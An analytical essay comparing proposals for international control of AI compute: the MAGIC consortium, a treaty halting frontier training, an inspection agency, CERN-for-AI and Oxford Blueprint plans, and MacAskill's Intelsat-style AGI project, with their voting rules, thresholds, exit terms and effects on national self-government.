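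Controlling chips works until training ends, but a model's weights can then be stolen and, unlike plutonium, copied any number of times. The computation needed for a given level of AI ability also falls from year to year, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little. Chips have many more everyday uses than enriched uranium, so controlling them intrudes further into ordinary life. But chips go out of date, which makes them hard to stockpile and gives whoever controls new supplies more leverage than a uranium seller has.

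### Three ways to move the powers

Proposals for international control of AI differ in which powers over compute they would take from states. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single laboratory with a monopoly on advanced training. The agreement that Scher and colleagues presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI would ban all frontier training until it was safe. Belfield would leave training with companies and states but have an agency inspect it.

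| | MAGIC | Halt agreement | Inspection agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power that leaves the state | To use and direct compute for advanced training | To use compute for advanced training, which nobody would then have | To keep inspectors out, and to buy new chips without passing their checks |
| Members | Open to all, perhaps led at first by the US and China | Open to all, with the US and China in charge | Probably the US and its allies, without China |
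| Threshold | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban above 10²⁴, approval needed above 10²² | Extra checks above about 10²⁶ |
| Main penalties | Loss of chips and chipmaking equipment | Sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military force | Loss of new chips |
| What states may still do | Build specialised AI and smaller models | Run existing models and train small ones | Train frontier models under supervision |

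The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is very low by current standards. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much compute, and even Apertus, the Swiss public model, probably exceeded the limit several times over.

### A single laboratory

MAGIC would be one highly secure site in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore, with its systems cut off from the internet. Its scientists would start with models at about the level of GPT-4, try to make them provably safe, and only then build more capable ones. Member states would order cloud companies, which already record the size of customers' jobs, to block large training runs outside MAGIC, and would check one another's enforcement. Because a government could train models on its own computers, Hausenloy and colleagues also suggest a register of advanced chips and export controls against states that don't join or that break the rules.

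The proposed Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would have a monopoly on advanced AI development, unlike most versions of a "CERN for AI", in which states pool resources but others remain free to compete. All MAGIC members would share the benefits, beginning with scientific results such as new medicines. Only vetted researchers would take part in the most sensitive work, and they could go to prison for disclosing it.

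Most countries have no frontier training capacity and could never afford to build it, so by joining they would lose no existing capacity and would gain a share in the international laboratory's. The value of that share would depend on who decided what the laboratory trained and who received the results, and the proposal contains no voting rules. Miotti and Wasil's *Taking control* (2023) uses "democratic oversight" to describe an arrangement in which world leaders and AI experts would decide when development was safe. Voters in a country such as Portugal would have little influence over that decision.

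### A halt with monitored chips

The halt agreement would not create such a laboratory. The longer version of the paper (2025) includes a complete draft treaty that would give members 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into declared sites open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect universities, hospitals and medium-sized companies. Members would also have to report chip transfers in advance and track new chips from the factory.

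Under the draft treaty, anyone planning a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and could use only techniques on an approved list. A hundred H100s can reach 10²² FLOP in about three days. Self-driving cars, medical technology and other safe uses could get exemptions. The treaty also bans research that would make general AI more capable, since better methods would let developers do more with the permitted computation.

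If inspectors suspected a hidden site, the state concerned would have to let them in within 24 hours, but only if the treaty's governing council unanimously approved the inspection. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. Scher and colleagues expect each country to rely heavily on its own intelligence services to watch the other, and the draft treaty also offers asylum to whistleblowers.

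This design follows most directly from the argument about harm to outsiders, because it limits the dangerous activity without creating a new owner for it. It also affects much more than training. A government could keep running its tax office on 4,000 H100s, but foreign inspectors would have continuing access to the building.

### An inspectorate

Belfield's agency would begin with national rules, under which companies would tell their governments about large training runs, assess the risks and submit to tests. The agency would develop common standards and check that governments enforced them. Like the IAEA, it would also promote the technology's peaceful use, partly by helping members get access to models and compute.

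Auditors could do much of the checking remotely. An auditor might send a mathematical puzzle to a randomly chosen chip, and a late answer could mean that the chip was busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn nothing about the content of the work. Auditors could also time a signal's return to help check whether a chip was in the country its owner had declared. Inspectors would eventually visit the largest sites to look for tampering.

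States that failed the checks could not import advanced chips until they complied. This would seriously hurt a country that buys its chips, but it would put little pressure on the United States, which has most of the world's compute and designs the leading chips. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory withhold parts of the supply chain from the United States, but both depend on it for their security. China, which Belfield expects to remain outside, could keep training on its own chips. The penalty would therefore be most severe for the states least able to train a dangerous model. Without China, the arrangement would also be closer to shared control by allies than to international control.

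Belfield's proposal could still be useful, since American companies carry out much of the world's frontier training and the US government might welcome outside checks. It would also require the least of member states, which would keep any training programmes they had and could run models at home much as before.

### Whether the great powers would agree

At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Neither leader offered to put compute under international control.

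The US and China have taken smaller steps. In September they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before release and keep humans in charge, as EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports. By 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions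 should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports.

The United Nations has mostly confined itself to advice and discussion. António Guterres, its secretary-general, spoke favourably in 2023 of an AI agency like the IAEA, but in 2025 the General Assembly instead created a scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments, neither of which can inspect data centres.

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They suggest building towards an agreement in stages, starting with joint declarations and secure communication channels, followed by confidential disclosures about data centres, and only then binding limits. The Chinese–American talks fit the early stages of that plan. But setting up a hotline does not require either country to give up data centres, and the atomic talks of 1946 failed over what each side would have to give up.

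Leaders may become more willing to accept international control if they are frightened enough. Finke notes that President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis leading to nuclear war at one in three or higher, and that states which shared such fears later accepted unusually intrusive inspections. Some developers already want governments to prepare. In mid-2026 Anthropic argued that the world needs a way to slow or temporarily halt frontier development, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Waiting until leaders are frightened is still a poor plan, because it relies on an accident bad enough to persuade the American and Chinese governments but mild enough to leave time for a treaty.

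### Two votes for the whole world

Under the halt agreement, only the United States and China would have votes at first. They would appoint the director, set the budget and amend the treaty, while other members could make recommendations and attend review conferences every three years. The council could admit more members only if both countries agreed. People elsewhere who object to depending on one foreign government might not feel much freer if they depended on these two.

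Scher and colleagues reply that the rules reflect the existing distribution of power. An agreement without the United States and China would achieve little, and neither country would let a majority of smaller states decide its AI policy. The need for unanimity also gives those smaller states some protection, since the United States could not, for example, use the council to punish Brazil over a trade dispute unless China agreed.

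That protection does not cover the use of force. Any member with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence could sabotage or bomb the site on its own if it judged the action necessary and proportionate. The council would review the action afterwards, but presumably the United States or China could veto a finding against itself. The draft rules out annexation and regime change and requires a public explanation. A small state would still have to trust the attacker's reading of the evidence, and such a reading was badly wrong about Iraq's supposed weapons in 2003. Requiring an independent technical finding before any attack would reduce the danger but also slow the response to a real emergency.

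A different worry about MAGIC is that, if its scientists succeeded, one institution would have the most capable AI in the world and no competitor. People who disliked its decisions couldn't switch to another provider, and the secrecy that protected the models from theft would also hide mistakes from voters. Hausenloy and colleagues mention a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative. This would allow some rivalry between research groups, but outsiders would still depend on a single organisation.

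Scher and colleagues defend international control as better than the present path, which they think could end with between one and ten people at a private company controlling superintelligence. This is a good reason to prefer a halt, under which nobody would have it. It's a weaker argument for MAGIC, which would eventually build very powerful systems itself and would need a convincing answer to the question of who would command them.

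### Hidden chips and cheaper training

At realistic efficiency, 10²⁴ FLOP would take one H100 about 80 years, so 1,000 H100s could exceed the limit in roughly a month. A cluster of that size draws about two megawatts, perhaps a fiftieth of what a frontier training run needs, and would be hard to detect from the air or from electricity records. Records of existing chips are also poor. Epoch's low and high estimates for chips smuggled into China differ by the equivalent of more than a million H100s.

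The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is low enough to give inspectors time to find a violation before it becomes dangerous. A model trained with slightly more compute than that would be much weaker than those that already exist, and a developer who wanted to match Grok 4 in secret would have to hide something like 100,000 H100s for five months.

Better training methods would use up that margin. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run at the limit could achieve in five years what takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, nearly half of Grok 4's total. To keep ability constant, the limit would have to fall over those five years to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below the level at which the draft treaty begins monitoring. After ten years, one H100 could match a run at today's limit in about half a day. Single inventions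 can also reduce the computation needed. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth of computation.

The draft treaty restricts research. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to make a long halt work. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers. Governments could enforce a ban on publishing new ideas more easily than a ban on coming up with them. The restrictions would probably slow progress, but they would also give governments a reason to watch scientists, and some governments would abuse it.

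MAGIC has the same problem, and Hausenloy and colleagues would lower their threshold over time. Belfield wants the threshold to rise but accepts that large efficiency gains would weaken the case for a compute-based system. All three designs are better suited to temporary control than to permanent control.

If an existing model can do much of the work of AI research, running it could be enough to produce better training methods. Scher and colleagues say a treaty would then have to control inference as well as training. Anthropic cited the prospect of AI improving itself as a reason to want the option of a pause. Controls on inference would affect the clusters that governments need for public services, so an agreement reached late would probably limit self-government more than one reached early.

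### Consent and the right to leave

States often limit their own freedom by treaty, and making binding promises is part of self-government. Global governance therefore need not sacrifice national self-determination, as Kratsios feared it could. Portugal, for example, has no say today over a training run in Tennessee. If it could get such runs limited by accepting the same limit itself, it would gain some control over its future and give up very little.

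How freely a state consents depends on what happens if it refuses. Under the halt agreement, non-members would lose access to large numbers of AI chips and could face attack if they tried to build superintelligence. An unlawful threat of force makes the resulting treaty void under international law, but ordinary economic pressure does not. A small state that signed to keep AI hardware for its hospitals would have legally consented, though not very freely.

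The argument from harm makes this less of a problem for the ban itself. If no people has a right to endanger everyone else, a ban on dangerous training doesn't need the consent of those it restrains, just as a law against poisoning a shared river doesn't need the polluter's consent. But that doesn't entitle the United States and China to decide alone when training becomes dangerous, who inspects whom or when the ban should end. Peoples living under the ban have a claim to a say in those decisions, even if they could never train a frontier model.

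States may also want to change their minds. Finke found that none of the comparable arms and environmental treaties set conditions for ending the whole treaty, and that they mostly dealt with how a single state could leave. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally can't withdraw from a treaty with no exit clause unless the parties meant to allow it or the treaty's nature implies it. Proposals for AI differ widely in their exit terms.

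- Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would let a state leave on six months' notice if it explained which extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk.
- Finke recommends four months, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre took to build, so that members could respond if an outsider began catching up.
- The halt agreement would require a year's notice. The departing state would also have to send its large clusters and chipmaking equipment abroad or disable them, and it would still face possible attack if it went on to develop superintelligence.

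An easy exit would defeat the purpose of a limit, since a state could leave with its chips and begin a forbidden training run the next day. But the halt agreement would also take away machines that only ran public services, so a country that withdrew because it thought the council was abusing its power could lose the computers its hospitals relied on. Letting a departing state keep those machines under continued inspection would be fairer. The state would then have obligations without a vote, but so would most members under the present draft.

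The halt would have no fixed end. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it after alignment researchers have a years-long record of success and experts agree that their methods work, but the council would decide. Finke prefers a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limit. Companies could prepare for the expiry date and lobby against renewal, but a fixed term would also let each people consent again in the light of new evidence. Joining would be an act of self-determination if a people could vote on renewal and leave without losing its public services, but a people that had to remain until two foreign governments agreed to release it would have surrendered some of its self-determination, even if the greater safety justified doing so.

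## Shared control by a group of states

A worldwide limit on training needs both the United States and China, but a smaller group of states could start buying computers together without either. Proposals for shared control range from a European research laboratory to an American-led monopoly on the most advanced AI, and a member's votes would give it far more influence in some of them than in others.

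### Cost, sites and votes

Pooling saves the most money on training. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) points out that training costs the same however many people use the model, while inference costs grow with the number of users. Suppose ten countries each spent US$1.4 billion on compute, the amount Canada set aside in 2024. At New Carlisle's price, each could buy 28,000 H100s and would need about 17 months to repeat Grok 4's training. Together they could do it in under two months. But ten separate clusters could process about as many queries as one shared cluster, so a state that only wants to run models gains much less from pooling.

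The members also have to decide where to put the machines. A host can enter the building and cut the power, whatever the treaty says, so a member that hosts none has to rely on the others' good faith or on technical locks. The members can divide the votes by contribution, by population or equally, but a state that pays a tenth of the cost and hosts half the machines could still lose every vote.

### What people mean by "CERN for AI"

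CERN is the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states set up in 1954 to share the cost of machines none of them could afford alone. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, invoked it in 2024 when she proposed a European AI Research Council to "pool all of our resources". In *CERN for AI*, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues found that similar proposals cost between €25 billion and €110 billion. The range is probably wide because people use the name "CERN for AI" for quite different institutions.

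- A European cluster would give universities and start-ups time on shared machines. Its members would gain the power to use compute, but not necessarily a frontier model.
- A safety laboratory would study how to make AI reliable. It would need a lot of compute for experiments, and might never offer a model to the public.
- A joint frontier developer would try to match OpenAI or Google and give its members training capacity.

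The comparison with CERN suits the first two arrangements better than the third, a joint developer. CERN publishes its results for physicists everywhere, which does its members no harm. A joint developer that published everything would give its rivals the models its members had paid for, and might give criminals a dangerous model.

### The Centre for Future Generations plan

Juijn and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, want a laboratory that makes trustworthy AI its main goal, explores methods that American companies neglect, and can still train large models. They advise the EU not to compete with those companies by using the same method, because the companies have more experience and will keep their advantage in computing hardware. The proposed budget covers three years.

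| Item | Cost (€ billion) |
|---|---|
| AI chips | 13 |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | 6.5 |
| Connections between chips | 5 |
| Staff | 4.5 |
| Energy | 1.5 |
| Other operations | 1 |
| Total | 31.5 |

The money would buy 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units, which together have roughly the computing power of a million H100s, and pay 3,000 staff an average of €500,000 a year. The machines would be on one to five campuses, because spreading them across every member state would slow training too much. With five campuses, each could repeat Grok 4's training in about ten weeks.

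Juijn and colleagues wanted the laboratory to be competitive by 2026. At the end of 2025 OpenAI alone had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, so even a laboratory built on time would have started well behind. This is less of a problem than it would be for a direct competitor, because research into reliability can succeed without the largest cluster. But the budget is only a first instalment, because the members would have to replace the chips after about four years.

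A follow-up paper, the International Center for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, sets out who would run the laboratory. Representatives of the member states would sit on its board and decide strategy, while a director handled daily business, much as at the European Space Agency. Two independent expert boards would advise them, one on whether the work still served the laboratory's mission and the other on training larger models and releasing them. Companies could contribute money and advice but would have no votes.

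EU and EEA states would found the laboratory with trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries could join a lower tier, with access to less sensitive work. Strategic decisions, including the admission of new members, could require both a supermajority of all full members and a separate supermajority of the founders. This would stop newcomers from outvoting the founders. The plan leaves the size of the supermajority to negotiation, so the number of small states needed to block a decision is unknown.

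The plan recommends a Joint Undertaking, a type of body that EU law provides for public and private research partnerships. It is quick to set up and can pay competitive salaries. But it also creates a problem for partners outside the EU, because EU institutions write the regulation that creates each Joint Undertaking and could amend it without a Canadian or British vote.

Members' access to the laboratory's models would also change as the models improved. At first the laboratory would publish the weights. Once that became too risky, it would license them to vetted companies, and it would keep the weights of the most dangerous models and sell only their answers. A member state would then be much like a customer of Anthropic, except that it would have a seat on the laboratory's board.

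### The Oxford Blueprint

Abecassis and colleagues make a more ambitious proposal in a November 2025 memo published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They argue that "bridge powers", countries with good researchers, data and some compute but without the scale to stay at the frontier alone, could build frontier models together. They don't name any members. Most of the hardware in the memo is European, though its authors also include researchers in Canada and South Korea and a former scientific adviser to the Indian government.

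The Blueprint's case starts from what these countries already have. In October 2025, the known clusters of the G7 countries other than the United States totalled 79,000 H100-equivalents. That would be enough to repeat Grok 4's training in six months, if the owners stopped all other work on them and the clusters could be used together across borders. The EU also plans five "gigafactories" with over 100,000 AI chips each. The members could share the cost of expert-labelled data, which is among the most expensive inputs to training.

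Abecassis and colleagues want the group to do a few large training runs and many small experiments, with bets on new methods in areas such as reasoning and reliability, rather than try to match American spending. They cite DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, which came fairly close to the frontier for less money. They also expect banks, hospitals and other cautious customers to pay for AI they can trust, a market in which countries with strong courts and data protection would have an advantage.

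Of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers on Google Scholar, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This figure is less encouraging than it looks, because it includes people such as a French researcher at a laboratory in California, who would have to be persuaded to move. According to the memo, good salaries, large machines and an ethical mission could "call home" many such people. These might well attract some, but American companies can also raise their offers.

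The memo projected that the leading training run would cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028. So far its projection has been too high, since the most expensive known run cost only hundreds of millions of dollars. Its projection for clusters was too low. It expected the servers and networking of the leading cluster to cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028. If servers made up 60 per cent of New Carlisle's cost, that site had already reached the 2028 figure in the first half of 2026.

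A group of rich middle powers could therefore probably afford to train a good model, but would struggle to pay for the experiments and new machines that keep a developer at the frontier. DeepSeek and Mistral are evidence that a developer can get close for less, but the memo describes their models as below the frontier. The claim that the partnership could catch up depends on an unpredictable research breakthrough.

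A model slightly behind the frontier might still be worth the money. States can download such models today, but Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to stop developers from publishing the most capable ones. Members of a partnership would keep getting new weights even if outside developers stopped publishing theirs. This is a better argument for the project than the memo's complaint about restrictive licences, which developers could hardly enforce against a government.

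The United States would keep some control over such a partnership through the supply of chips. The paper acknowledges in a note that computing power in practice means "U.S.-produced GPUs," and it assumes in another note that members can keep buying them. The United States could allow the first cluster to open and then withhold the chips for the second.

The memo also gives no voting formula. It recommends appointed managers with broad discretion under the members' oversight, and access to models in proportion to each state's contribution. A small contributor would get some access, but the terms don't settle whether it could block a decision to withdraw it.

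### How Intelsat shared satellites

Intelsat is a precedent for shared control with an exact division of votes. In the early 1960s the United States was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites. Congress created a private company, COMSAT, in 1962 to build a global satellite system with other countries. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European states signed interim agreements that set up Intelsat to own the system. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system, realised that they lacked the technology, and negotiated the best terms they could get.

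Members had votes in proportion to their expected use, which negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1 per cent, with a guaranteed minimum of 50.5 per cent as others joined. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5 per cent in addition to the American votes, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. For some of these decisions, such as budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5 per cent, so the Europeans could delay a launch but not block it permanently. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

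Intelsat's first satellite went up in 1965, and by 1969 the system covered every continent. The interim agreements obliged the members to negotiate permanent ones, which took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40 per cent. COMSAT, which had managed the system from the start, handed management to Intelsat by 1979. Members privatised Intelsat in 2001, after competition from regional satellites and undersea cables had made it less useful to rich countries.

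The United States had good reasons to share control of the satellites, since it wanted goodwill in developing countries and needed ground stations abroad. Forethought thinks Washington depends on its allies even more for AI, because of their chipmaking equipment and researchers. That is true of inputs, but not of operation. An international phone network is useless unless other countries connect to it, while an American company can train and sell a model without any foreign government's cooperation in running it.

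### Intelsat for AGI

William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research group Forethought, adapted this design in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026). The paper is a work in progress, and MacAskill expects its details to be wrong, but it is concrete enough to check. He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The project would build AGI first and superintelligence later.

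It would have nine founders. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because the chip industry needs their products. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan to make it easier for China to join later. He also leaves out China, because he presumes the United States would not accept it as a founder.

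| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10%, half of it split equally and half by population | Unclear |
| Later buyers | 23%, sold in stages | States yes, companies no |

The project would hire a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than the company would otherwise attempt. MacAskill hopes this would create a lead large enough for the developers to slow down or pause at dangerous moments. Members would need the project's approval to train any model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice what Grok 4 took, but a national project on the scale of Switzerland's Apertus could still go ahead without it.

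A non-member country that trained nothing above the limit would be in good standing. It would get a share of the profits, cheap but restricted access to models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Members would exclude all other countries from trade in AI.

Each state with more than 1 per cent of the investment would have a seat on the board, which could exclude some of the founders. If the eight partners divided their 15 per cent according to the size of their economies, New Zealand would have about 0.2 per cent. The Netherlands, included in large part for its lithography machines, would have near 1 per cent.

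### Counting the votes

Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have on its own. Its partners could argue about those decisions but could not outvote it.

MacAskill's proposal requires major decisions to win two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These decisions include when to deploy a model or release its weights, and which values developers must build into it. With nine founders, six must agree, so any four can block a decision. To pass one, the United States would have to persuade five of its eight partners.

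The vote requirement protects the partners less reliably, because the American share of the votes depends on who else has them. Companies can buy only non-voting equity.

| Who votes | US share of votes | Can the US reach two-thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Holders of all the equity | 52% | No |
| Everyone except companies, which have bought the whole 23% | 52/77, or 67.5% | Yes |
| Only the founders, if countries in good standing also have no votes | 52/67, or 77.6% | Yes |

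In the first case, the United States would need another 14.7 per cent, and its eight partners would have 15. The founders could therefore outvote everyone else on a major decision only if almost all of them agreed. In the second case, the United States would have 67.5 per cent of the votes, just above the threshold, but would fall below it if other states bought more than one of the 23 percentage points. The United States would also have 67.5 per cent on the first day, before anyone had bought the remaining shares, if unsold shares carried no votes.

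MacAskill's draft treaty is unclear about whether countries in good standing could vote. It ties votes to equity, which suggests they could, but it also lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and these countries need not be members. If they cannot vote, the United States would keep two-thirds of the votes until other states had bought more than 11 of the 23 points.

In the last two cases, only the rule that two-thirds of the founders must agree would restrain the United States, but the draft treaty omits this rule and requires only two-thirds of the vote share. The United States might therefore be able to deploy a model, declare a country not in good standing or amend the treaty without the support of any ally. The omission looks like a drafting mistake, since MacAskill presents the founders' rule as a meaningful limit on American power. Adding the rule to the treaty would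 fix the problem, provided that it also applied to amendments.

Under each of these rules, the United States would always have more than a third of the votes, so it could block any major decision.

### Kill switches and divided weights

Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States, and MacAskill worries that the American government might seize them once AGI existed. His proposal therefore includes two technical safeguards that the draft treaty lacks. Leaders of all the founding states would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could unlock them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

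Since 1979, cryptographers have known how to divide a secret like this. They hide the key in a random curve, a polynomial of degree five, and give each founder one point on it. Any six founders can combine their points to recover the key, but five can learn nothing about it.

Dividing the key among the founders protects a stored model much better than a running one. The chips can only run the model with unlocked weights, so a usable copy stays inside the machines for as long as the model is in service. Tamper-resistant hardware can make that copy hard to extract, but a government that controls the building has the time and skilled engineers to attempt it.

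Kill switches would let partners stop the machines but not keep them running. They work best on a model in use, but engineers at the site might find a way to disconnect them first. If the switches did work and any one founder could use them, a quarrel with a single government could stop public services in all nine countries. Requiring several leaders to act together would make an accident or a bluff less likely, but would also give a host more time to disconnect the switches.

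### EuroHPC and Canada

States already share computers on a smaller scale. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, an EU body, combines European and national money to buy supercomputers and fund research on them. Canada became its 39th participating state on 30 October 2026 (EuroHPC JU, *Canada Becomes the 39th Participating State of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking*, 2026; TechSpot, *Europe and Canada team up in AI computing alliance*, 2026). In a joint statement at their Montréal summit the same day, Canada and the European Union (2026) also promised to work together on "trusted and sovereign cloud and compute infrastructure".

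Canadian researchers and start-ups get access to JUPITER in Germany and the other supercomputers that the EU helps to fund (Loupia, *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs*, 2026). Loupia adds that Europe and Canada together still lag behind the giant American data centres. JUPITER is among the ten most powerful systems on the TOP500 list of supercomputers (EuroHPC JU, *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings*, 2026), but it has only about 24,000 AI chips. If each is equivalent to roughly one H100, JUPITER has 3 or 4 per cent of New Carlisle's capacity and would need 20 months to repeat Grok 4's training.

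Of the four powers over compute, Canada has mainly gained use. The machines are in Europe, and the host states could end that use, though they have little reason to. Most of the AI chips in EuroHPC's older systems came from Nvidia, and the US government could require its approval for replacements. TechSpot's headline, which calls the alliance one "that doesn't depend on Washington", is therefore fair only as a description of who runs the machines.

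EuroHPC, Europe's shared supercomputing programme, shows that states can start a computing pool with modest machines and expand it. The Logic, a Canadian news site, reported that the EU wanted Canada to become the first "offshore" member, and that Britain already belonged. Member governments have mostly used the machines for separate scientific projects, so EuroHPC is not yet evidence that dozens of governments can train a frontier model together.

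### Whether a group can move fast enough

EuroHPC was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it, which is quick for an international body, but hiring went less well. EU auditors found that its 2023 recruitment added only 21 people, for a total of 36. Abecassis and colleagues reported that its second exascale machine, Alice Recoque in France, was due in 2026, but EuroHPC now expects it in 2027. The record for computing power at a single site has recently more than tripled each year, so a delay of that length would leave a frontier project far behind.

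A smaller group can agree faster, which is one of MacAskill's reasons for having only nine founders. Members can also leave daily decisions to managers, as both European proposals recommend. But every veto that protects a small state also lets it cause delay. Intelsat's 60-day rule was a sensible compromise, because it gave a minority time to negotiate without letting it hold up a launch forever. The rule would suit decisions about budgets and new data centres much better than the release of a dangerous model, where waiting is often safer.

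### The people outside the group

The nine founding countries of MacAskill's project have about 9 per cent of the world's population. If nearly every country were in good standing, India would receive about 0.9 per cent of the equity from the 10 per cent reserve, and Portugal about 0.03 per cent. MacAskill calls the founding group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control.

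The European proposals also leave out most of humanity, although EuroHPC launched a supercomputing network for AI with Latin America and the Caribbean in September 2026 (EuroHPC JU, *Europe and Latin America strengthen digital ties with High-Performance Computing and AI*, 2026). Exclusion from a European laboratory is less serious than exclusion from the governing group in MacAskill's plan. A country outside the laboratory, such as Kenya, could go on training models and buying AI as before. Under MacAskill's plan, nine governments would decide how large a model Kenya could train and would cut it out of AI trade if it disobeyed. A body that makes rules for outsiders owes them a say in those rules, which a share of the profits doesn't provide.

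Like MAGIC, the plan would put the most capable AI in the world under a single organisation. MacAskill lists this concentration of power among his main hesitations, since well-regulated private companies would at least compete. He replies that a coalition of democracies is less likely to turn authoritarian than one democracy acting alone, because each member would insist on checks against the others. He also argues that since few democratic leaders want a dictatorship, the typical leader in a group is much less likely to want one than a single leader picked at random.

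This argument holds only for decisions in which the typical leader has a say. The American government would make ordinary decisions alone, whatever its character, and the other eight leaders could not outvote it. The founders' rule gives them a say on major decisions, so how widely the argument applies depends on which decisions count as major.

### When a minority vote is real control

A vote gives its holder some control only if it can change a result. From 1958 the six members of the European Economic Community sometimes used weighted voting. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two, and Luxembourg one, and a proposal generally needed 12 of the 17. Because the other five states all had even numbers of votes, their votes for a proposal could never total 11, so Luxembourg could never change the result under this rule, despite having almost 6 per cent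 of the votes. The eight partners in MacAskill's plan would likewise be unable to change the result of any ordinary decision.

The partners would have much more influence over major decisions under the founders' rule. A state that feared a decision would need only three allies to block it, and the supplier states could often find them because they have enough in common. But MacAskill's list of major decisions doesn't include prices or the division of computing time between members. If those are ordinary decisions, the Dutch government could help choose a model's values but have no power to ensure that its tax office got enough computing time to run the model.

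The value of a blocking minority also depends on what happens when members fail to agree. A blocking minority can keep things as they are, so it protects a state that already has access but does not help one that is asking for it. If the treaty guarantees each member's access unless the others vote to end it, four founders can prevent a cut-off. If access expires every year unless the members vote to renew it, four founders can cause a cut-off by blocking the renewal. A small state should therefore care more about whether access continues by default than about gaining another percentage point of votes.

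With the right default, a minority can have enough control to avoid domination, even though it can't direct the project. No other member could cut it off at will, and a coalition would first have to win over states that might be cut off next. This protection depends on the members' willingness to obey the vote, especially the member with half the data centres.

Bargaining power outside the organisation can make up for some weakness inside it. In 1964 the Europeans accepted poor terms from Intelsat because they couldn't build satellites of their own, but they secured a promise to renegotiate, and the American share of the votes fell within a decade. MacAskill's treaty would also be temporary, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The United States might be far stronger by then, so its partners would do better to settle the permanent voting rules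 while it still needed their lithography machines and memory chips.

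## Which interests of self-government survive when the compute is abroad

A country with no frontier compute, and at most a small vote over anyone else's, still has a parliament, courts and a police force. It can lose some parts of its self-government to a foreign supplier and keep others, so each part has to be considered separately.

In a hypothetical country of ten million people, the government owns no advanced chips and runs three services on a closed model that a foreign company trained and hosts abroad. The tax office uses the model to check returns and choose which to audit. Judges use it to summarise case files and draft rulings, which they correct and sign. Hospitals use it to read scans and to decide which patients a doctor should see first.

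### Agency under constraint

Scholars who think full independence in AI is out of reach have proposed "agency" as a better aim. *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (Belli, 2026) argues that a state can depend on foreign technology and keep its agency if it can switch suppliers, impose conditions on them, adapt their products and take part in making the rules. Belli calls this "agency under constraint". It relies on interoperability, meaning common standards that let a customer move its data and software elsewhere, and on openness, meaning code and models that local engineers can inspect and change. Compute belongs to only one of the eight layers of AI that Belli examines, which also include data, energy, education and cybersecurity.

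Belli would judge a "sovereign" project by whether it gives the country more independent choices, reduces lock-in and preserves openness without creating new weaknesses. If the country in the example launched a national court assistant that still ran on the foreign company's model, judges might like it better, but the country would have no more choice than before and would find it no easier to leave that company.

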